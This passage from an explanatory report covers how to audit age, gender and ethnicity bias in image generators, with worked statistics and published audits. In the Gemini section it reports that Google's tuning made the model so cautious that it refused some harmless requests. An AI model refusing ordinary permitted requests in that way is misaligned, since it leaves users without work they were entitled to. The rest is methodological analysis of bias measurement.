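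This is good evidence that the training data shape the generator's gender balance, but it doesn't measure amplification. If a generator doubled every departure from 50%, a straight line would still predict its results perfectly. The collection is also only a stand-in for the training data, since Stable Diffusion was trained on subsets of a larger collection. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the relevant images showed people who weren't White.

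Outsiders can't run these comparisons on most current commercial generators. OpenAI, for example, describes the training data for ChatGPT Images 2.5 only in general terms, such as public internet data and material from partners and users.

### What the user wanted

The appropriate reference population can also depend on the user's prompt. "A German soldier in 1943" restricts the person's ethnicity much more than "a soldier" does. Google's Gemini diversified both kinds of prompt in the same way, and depicted some German soldiers of 1943 as people of color.

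Google launched the feature in early February 2024 and suspended its images of people about three weeks later, on 22 February. The next day, Raghavan explained that Google had tuned it to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. He said the tuning didn't account for prompts that clearly shouldn't produce a range, and that the model also became so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

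MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024) gives examples of the inaccurate images discussed in Raghavan's post: racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers and non-White people in images of the US Founding Fathers. These images would have scored highly on a diversity measure such as entropy, which uses no reference population.

OpenAI tested for this kind of error in its March 2025 evaluation of 4o image generation. The prompts implied demographics without stating them, as in "The founding fathers". DALL·E 3 produced the expected attributes in 92% of results, and 4o did so in 97%. OpenAI didn't publish the number of prompts, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

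A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a generator takes account of history, because one that drew White men for every prompt would also get the Founding Fathers right. The test is more informative for prompts where the generator's default would be wrong, and OpenAI included at least one such prompt, "A stereotypical Indian person".

The test also covers only cases in which OpenAI expects everyone to have the same attributes, but many historical groups were mixed. About a tenth of Union soldiers in the American Civil War were Black, so a generator that always drew them as White or drew half of them as Black would be inaccurate. An auditor needs historical shares for such prompts, just as they need workforce shares for present-day surgeons.

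OpenAI's 2026 system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and ChatGPT Images 2.5 contain no results for this test, so it is unclear how the current models would score.

### Realism and wider representation

The case for realism is strongest when people treat the images as information. If half the construction workers in a set of images are women, a viewer who doesn't know the industry could conclude that it has few barriers to women, even though women hold only 4% of the jobs. Realism also gives auditors a target they can check against data instead of their own preferences.

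The case for wider representation is that images may influence who feels able to enter a profession. Hartley and Fisher argue that people come to associate a job with a gender when they repeatedly see that gender depicted in it. They are concerned about the lack of women in images of surgeons and the lack of men in images of obstetricians and gynaecologists, even though most doctors in that specialty are women. A generator that accurately reflected the workforce would reproduce both imbalances.

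A generator that matches the reference population can also produce images in which individual users rarely see members of small groups. About 6% of American physicians are Black. If a generator matched that figure, someone who requested four images of a doctor would see no Black doctor 78% of the time.

The best reference population depends partly on how people will use the images. An illustration for an article about who works in surgery should probably reflect the workforce, while a school's careers brochure has good reason to show a wider range of people. An auditor usually can't know how people will use the images, so it makes sense to compare the results with both the workforce and parity.

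Some results are bad by both standards. If the share of men in the images is further from 50% than the real share, and in the same direction, the images are both unrealistic and less balanced than the workforce. For example, 96% of Midjourney's chief executives were men, compared with 73.2% in real hospitals. Imagen's chief medical officers were 53% men, which is between parity and the real share of 85.7%. Someone who wants wider representation would count that as a success, even though it is almost 33 points from the real share.

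## Analysing age, ethnicity and gender together

Suppose a generator draws 100 accountants. Fifty are women and 50 look over 40, so an auditor who counts gender and age separately finds parity on both. The full table looks quite different:

| | 40 or younger | Over 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Men | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The pictures contain no older women and no younger men. The separate totals for age and gender would be the same if each of the four combinations had 25 people.

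A joint share is the proportion of all images that have a given combination of attributes. Here the joint share of women over 40 is 0%. A conditional share is the proportion of images with one attribute that also have another. Here 0% of the women and 100% of the men look over 40. The joint share measures how often a user will see an older woman. It can be low because the generator draws few women or because it draws women as young, and only the conditional shares distinguish between these explanations.

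Two attributes interact when the share of one depends on the other, for example when the share of women differs between age groups. An auditor then can't calculate their joint share by multiplying their separate shares. If half of the accountants are women and half are over 40, women over 40 would make up 25% (0.5 × 0.5) of the accountants without an interaction.

Marginal shares do limit the joint share. If a proportion $a$ of the images show women and $b$ show people over 40, the share showing women over 40 lies between $\max(0,\,a+b-1)$ and $\min(a,b)$. For the accountants, that range is 0% to 50%. Real audits can also leave the joint share undetermined. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* counted 54 women and 206 people in the older age band among DALL·E 3's 400 executives but didn't cross-tabulate gender and age, so the number of older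 women could be anywhere from 0 to 54.

### Testing for an interaction

In a less extreme set of 100 accountants, 10 of the 50 women and 40 of the 50 men look over 40. The odds of looking over 40 are 40 to 10 for men and 10 to 40 for women, so the odds ratio is 4 ÷ 0.25, or 16. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no interaction.

A log-linear model describes the expected count $\mu_{ga}$ for gender $g$ and age band $a$:

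$$\ln\mu_{ga}=\lambda+\lambda_g+\lambda_a+\lambda_{ga}$$

The terms $\lambda_g$ and $\lambda_a$ reproduce the marginal shares, and $\lambda_{ga}$ is the interaction. Without the interaction, the model predicts 25 people in each combination. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences between observed and predicted counts, each divided by the predicted count. Here it is 4 × 15²/25 = 36, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

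Logistic regression tests the same thing from another angle. If $p$ is the chance that a person looks over 40, and $M$ is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1M.$$

The logarithm of the odds ratio, $\beta_1$, is 2.77, with a standard error of 0.5. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 6 to 43. This model is easier to extend. A separate constant for each occupation restricts the comparison to women and men in the same job. Adding ethnicity and its product with $M$ tests whether the age gap between women and men differs between ethnic groups, which is a three-way interaction.

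Two cells in the table for the first set of accountants are empty, so neither the odds ratio nor ordinary logistic regression gives a finite estimate. Fisher's exact test can still be used, because it calculates the probability of such a table directly.

### Age and gender in images from the web

The largest study of this interaction used images from the web, not generated ones. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, analysed nearly 1.4 million images and video frames. They searched Google in August 2020 for 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and had three crowd workers label each face by gender and by one of seven age bands. They added existing collections in which the ages came from other sources, and found that women were younger than men in every collection.

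| Images | Source of the ages | Number of images | How much younger women were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, gender not specified | Human coders | 161,484 | 0.37 bands |
| Google, gender specified | Human coders | 495,551 | 0.29 bands |
| Wikipedia, social categories | Human coders | 14,709 | 0.71 bands |
| IMDb, celebrities | Birth and photo dates | 451,562 | 6.5 years |
| Wikipedia, celebrities | Birth and photo dates | 57,972 | 3.3 years |
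| Google, celebrities | Birth and photo dates | 149,889 | 5.4 years |
| UTK, photographs from across the web | Software | 24,106 | 5.1 years |
| Adience, photographs from Flickr | Software | 17,492 | 0.18 bands |

The study found a difference in the same direction in news photographs and YouTube videos. In one video collection, 33% of the women and 20% of the men were labelled "young".

The sizes of the gaps aren't comparable across the table. Some of the coders' age bands covered ten years (25–34) and others 20 (35–54), so a gap of a third of a band doesn't represent a fixed number of years. Flickr's bands also differed from the coders'.

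The agreement in direction is still good evidence, because the methods have different weaknesses. Human coders and software may both estimate women to be younger than men of the same age. Dates of birth can't have this bias, but they were available only for celebrities, whose careers may favour young women more than careers such as accountancy do. Guilbeault and colleagues also tested their coders on faces of known age and gender and found no bias by gender.

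To find out whether the images distort reality, the researchers needed the ages of women and men in real occupations. Official tables didn't give age and gender together for individual occupations, so they matched 867 of their categories to census occupations and grouped these into five industries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had published median ages by gender for those industries for 2019 to 2023. In sales, natural resources and management, the age gap in the images exceeded the real one every year. In sales, services and production, women in the workforce were older than men every year, but the images showed men as older.

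The reversals are more convincing than the exact sizes of the gaps, because the image figures weight every occupation in an industry equally, while the official medians count every worker. A huge occupation such as cashier therefore dominates only the official figure. Industry averages also can't show whether the images of any single job are wrong.

Men were more likely to look older than women in occupations with higher status and earnings, but these links were weak, with correlations of 0.08 and 0.11.

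The study also suggests why joint shares matter for what viewers believe. In an experiment with 459 Americans, some participants searched Google for a picture of an occupation and then estimated the average age of people in that job. Those who picked a woman gave estimates 1.75 years lower than those of a control group that had searched for unrelated things, and those who picked a man gave estimates 0.64 years higher. Participants chose the pictures themselves, so the beliefs that guided their choice could explain part of the difference between these two groups.

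A final experiment used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to write and score almost 40,000 résumés. The scores, out of 100, rose with the applicant's age, by 0.04 points more per year for men than for women. Over 30 years that difference adds up to 1.2 points, a small effect that separate averages for age and gender would not have shown.

### Age by gender in generated images

Most of the web images predate today's image generators, so they show what a generator might have learned rather than what it draws. In *Bias in Generative AI*, Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues (2024) tested Midjourney, DALL·E 2 and a version of Stable Diffusion, all now obsolete. They requested "A portrait of" someone in each of 1,016 occupations and used a commercial face-analysis service to estimate age and gender in the resulting images, about 8,000 in total. Men looked older than women in the images from all three generators.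 The paper shows the average ages only in a chart.

Zhou and colleagues had only two to four images per occupation, so they had to average over all jobs. Women made up 23% to 42% of the people, depending on the generator, and probably appeared in different jobs from the men. The age gap could therefore reflect the jobs as well as the way the generators draw women. The women also smiled more, but smiling tends to raise software's age estimates for young faces, so it probably didn't create the gap.

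Google's figures for Imagen 3 have the same limitation, but joint shares can be calculated from them. Women who looked 35 or older made up about 5% of everyone shown, and men who looked that age made up about 26%.

*The Digital Mirror* gives full counts for images from March and April 2024. It used 85 occupations from Finnish statistics, requested four images of each from DALL·E 3 and Ideogram, and recorded wrinkles and grey hair as signs of ageing instead of estimating ages.

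| | Women with signs of ageing | Men with signs of ageing | Gap (points) | Odds ratio, men to women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideogram | 29 of 153 (19.0%) | 62 of 138 (44.9%) | 26.0 | 3.5 |
| DALL·E 3 | 1 of 39 (2.6%) | 60 of 272 (22.1%) | 19.5 | 10.8 |
| Both combined | 30 of 192 (15.6%) | 122 of 410 (29.8%) | 14.1 | 2.3 |

The gap in the combined data is smaller than in either generator. Ideogram drew more people with signs of ageing, and it also drew four-fifths of the women, which raises the women's combined figure. Anyone who read only the last row would underestimate the interaction. The Mantel–Haenszel method avoids this by comparing women with men inside each generator before combining the results:

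$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{\sum_j a_jd_j/n_j}{\sum_j b_jc_j/n_j}$$

For generator $j$, $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the numbers of men with and without signs of ageing, $c_j$ and $d_j$ are the corresponding numbers of women, and $n_j$ is the total. The result is 4.1.

Ideogram has the stronger interaction when measured in percentage points, but DALL·E 3 has the stronger one when measured by odds ratio. DALL·E 3's odds ratio is based on only one woman with wrinkles, and its 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 80, so the data are insufficient to determine which generator has the stronger interaction.

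Occupation is a bigger problem because it can create an age gap between women and men even when the generator treats them alike within each job. Of DALL·E 3's 39 women, 36 were in jobs where women are the majority in Finland. A smaller part of the same study shows how large the effect could be. Ideogram drew wrinkles on 38 of 43 professors and none of 38 students, and 30 of the professors but only 17 of the students were men. If female and male professors were equally likely to have wrinkles, 34% of the women and 56% of the men across both roles would have them.

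Fraser and colleagues studied images from October 2022, which they requested with adjectives such as "wealthy" or "likable" instead of occupations. For each adjective, they plotted the average age of the people shown against their average gender. For Midjourney, the adjectives fell close to a line from younger women to older men. None produced mostly older women, and only "competitive" produced mostly younger men.

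Such a plot shows that adjectives which produce men also tend to produce older people, but it can't show how age and gender combine within the images for one adjective. The 100 accountants at the start of this section would be plotted exactly in the middle, and so would a set with 25 people in each combination of age and gender.

### Ethnicity by gender, and age by ethnicity

Sufian and colleagues tested five open models in 2025 and reported ethnicity and gender separately. The joint shares can still be worked out where everyone pictured in an occupation had the same ethnicity or gender. FLUX.1-dev's chief executives were all White and 3% were women, so 3% were White women and none were women of colour. Kandinsky 3.0's caregivers were all women and 75% were Black, so 75% were Black women. Its chief executives were all men, so Black women made up most of its images of a low-status job but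 none of its images of a high-status one.

It is impossible to test whether ethnicity and gender interact within either of Kandinsky's two jobs, because the images of each job show only one gender. The interaction is between the job and the combination of ethnicity and gender. For jobs with less extreme results, separate figures for ethnicity and gender don't show whether the two interact. For example, Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew 27% of its lawyers as Black, but readers can't tell how many of those Black lawyers were women.

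Darker-skinned women were also rare in the images that Fraser and colleagues examined. In all three generators they tested, the adjective "poor" tended to produce darker-skinned men, while "traditional" produced darker-skinned women.

There is less evidence on age by ethnicity. In the patient images that Wiegand and colleagues coded, covering 15 stigmatised diseases, White people were more often elderly than other patients in all four generators. This may not be a bias, because the diseases in the study that mainly affect White people peak at an average age of 42, and the others at 34. Women also looked younger than men in all four generators, but the researchers drew no firm conclusion from this because some of the diseases start earlier in women and others start earlier in men. Age gaps in images of occupations also need to be checked against the ages of real workers.

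### Forty-two combinations and 100 images

Two genders, seven ethnic groups and three age bands make 42 combinations, so an audit with 100 images per job averages 2.4 images per combination. Rare combinations get far fewer. If 24% of generated surgeons are women, 6% are Black and 5% look over 60, and the attributes are independent, only 0.07% are Black women who look over 60. A set of 100 images would contain none 93% of the time, and an auditor would need almost 7,000 images to expect five.

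Published audits fall far short of such numbers. Sadeghiani (2025) examined women, Black people, age groups and people with visible disabilities in 444 images of 37 occupations from three generators, or 12 images per occupation and four per occupation from each generator. Gupta and Brown had 8,000 images, but only 100 for each occupation and model, too few to fill 42 combinations. Merging categories puts more images in each combination, but it hides the groups that the analysis was meant to reveal.

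Auditors can limit false positives by choosing a few comparisons in advance. The 42 combinations form 861 pairs, and testing them all at the 5% level would produce about 43 false positives if there were no real differences. An auditor might instead compare only the shares of women and men who look over 40. If the true shares are 20% for women and 40% for men, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 190 images when 24% of the people shown are women, and about 1,600 when only 2% are.

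Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, avoided that drawback by requesting the two genders separately. They registered their hypotheses before using three generators to produce 384 portraits of "a man" and 384 of "a woman" in March and April 2025. They had planned to code smiling as yes or no, but everyone in the DALL·E 3 portraits smiled and almost nobody in the Midjourney ones did, so they measured the curve of the lips instead. The women smiled more intensely and tilted their heads more than the men, and their faces were less prominent in the frame.

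Prompts that name a combination of attributes can produce enough images to analyse even the rarest combinations. *Evaluating diversity and stereotypes amongst AI generated representations of healthcare providers* used such prompts with DALL·E in 2022 and 2023, combining five racial groups, two sexes and several medical jobs. It generated only four images per term, but a larger audit could generate more. These prompts can show how old a "Black female doctor" looks, but not how often one appears when a user asks only for a doctor.

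Another remedy is to pool occupations. Twenty jobs with 100 images each give 2,000 images, or 48 per combination on average. The auditor should still compare people within each job to avoid the problem with the professors and students, using either the Mantel–Haenszel method or a logistic model with a constant for every job. Both methods estimate one average interaction across jobs, which can hide a job where the gap is reversed.

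Partial pooling is a compromise between one estimate for all jobs and a separate one for each. The model assumes that the jobs' true interactions vary around a common average $\bar\beta$ with standard deviation $\tau$. If job $j$ alone gives an estimate $b_j$ with standard error $s_j$, the model reports approximately

$$\hat\beta_j=w_jb_j+(1-w_j)\bar\beta,\qquad w_j=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s_j^2}.$$

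Suppose the average log odds ratio is 1.2 and $\tau$ is 0.5. Surgeons and librarians both have an estimate of 2.4, which is an odds ratio of 11. The surgeons' estimate has a standard error of 1 because few of them are women, so it gets a weight of 0.2 and shrinks to 1.44, an odds ratio of 4.2. The librarians' standard error is 0.25, so their weight is 0.8 and their estimate falls only to 2.16, an odds ratio of 8.7.

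A model that pools data across occupations makes extreme results from a handful of images less likely to be presented as headline findings, but it also moves estimates for occupations that really are unusual towards the average. If a generator never draws a female surgeon, the model will still produce an estimate of the age gap between male and female surgeons, based entirely on other occupations. Auditors should therefore publish the raw counts next to the model's estimates.

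An audit of many jobs can sensibly combine one or two planned contrasts with partial pooling across jobs. The full table of 42 combinations is still worth publishing as a description that later audits can add to.

### Coding errors that look like an interaction

Suppose a panel of viewers judges that 40% of the women and 40% of the men in a set of images look over 40. Labelling software classifies 90% of these men as over 40 but only 70% of these women, perhaps because make-up hides their wrinkles. It also labels 5% of the remaining men and women as over 40. It will therefore report that 39% of the men and 31% of the women look over 40.

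This eight-point gap comes entirely from the software's errors. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, it would be highly statistically significant, and more images would only make the false result look more certain. Correcting each figure with the error rates for that gender gives 40% for both, whereas correcting both with the software's average error rates would leave a gap.

Errors in the gender label can do the same. If software uses short grey hair as a sign that someone is a man, it may mislabel 15 of 100 older women as men but no younger women. An audit of 100 older women and 100 older men would then count 85 women and 115 men.

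Labelling errors that are equally common in every group tend to make a real interaction look weaker. An auditor therefore has to measure error rates within combinations, such as age errors for women and men separately. The hand-labelled sample, like the audit itself, will then have too few images of rare combinations. Crossed prompts are an easy way to generate more, provided that the faces they produce are about as hard to label as those from open prompts.

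### Correcting one attribute can shift another

Interactions also matter when a developer tries to correct a skew in one attribute. Luo and colleagues added ethnic terms to the prompt "tennis player" in SDXL Turbo, an open model, left gender unspecified, and measured the share of women in the images.

| Prompt | Women | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis player | 50.9% | |
| White tennis player | 56.3% | +5.3 |
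| Black tennis player | 40.0% | −10.9 |
| East Asian tennis player | 35.3% | −15.6 |
| South Asian tennis player | 21.9% | −29.1 |

The figures don't support Luo and colleagues' description of the groups other than South Asian as balanced. Nearly all of the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of images out of 320. With samples of that size, chance could explain the change for White players but not the drops for Black and East Asian players.

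If a developer corrected the ethnic balance by adding one of the four terms to each request at random, ethnicity would be evenly distributed, but the share of women would fall from 51% to 38%. South Asian women would make up 5% of all the players, and South Asian men 20%. A score for ethnic diversity would show the improvement in ethnic balance but not the gender imbalance.

This result comes from one prompt in one model, so the size of the effect may be unusual. Luo and colleagues suggest that the training data contain few South Asian sportswomen, but they didn't test this.

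The diversity prompts that Raza and colleagues tried had a similar side effect. In Imagen 4's images of chief executives, the White share fell from 100% to zero and the share of women rose from 50% to 90%. Both marginal shares changed in the direction the prompt's wording suggests, but White women, who had been half of the executives, no longer appeared.

A developer can reduce the problem by choosing ethnicity and gender together from a table of target joint shares and adding both to the prompt. Age can still shift, because a generator may draw a "South Asian woman" younger than a "White man" in the same job. An audit should compare the full joint table before and after the correction, including attributes the developer didn't intend to change.
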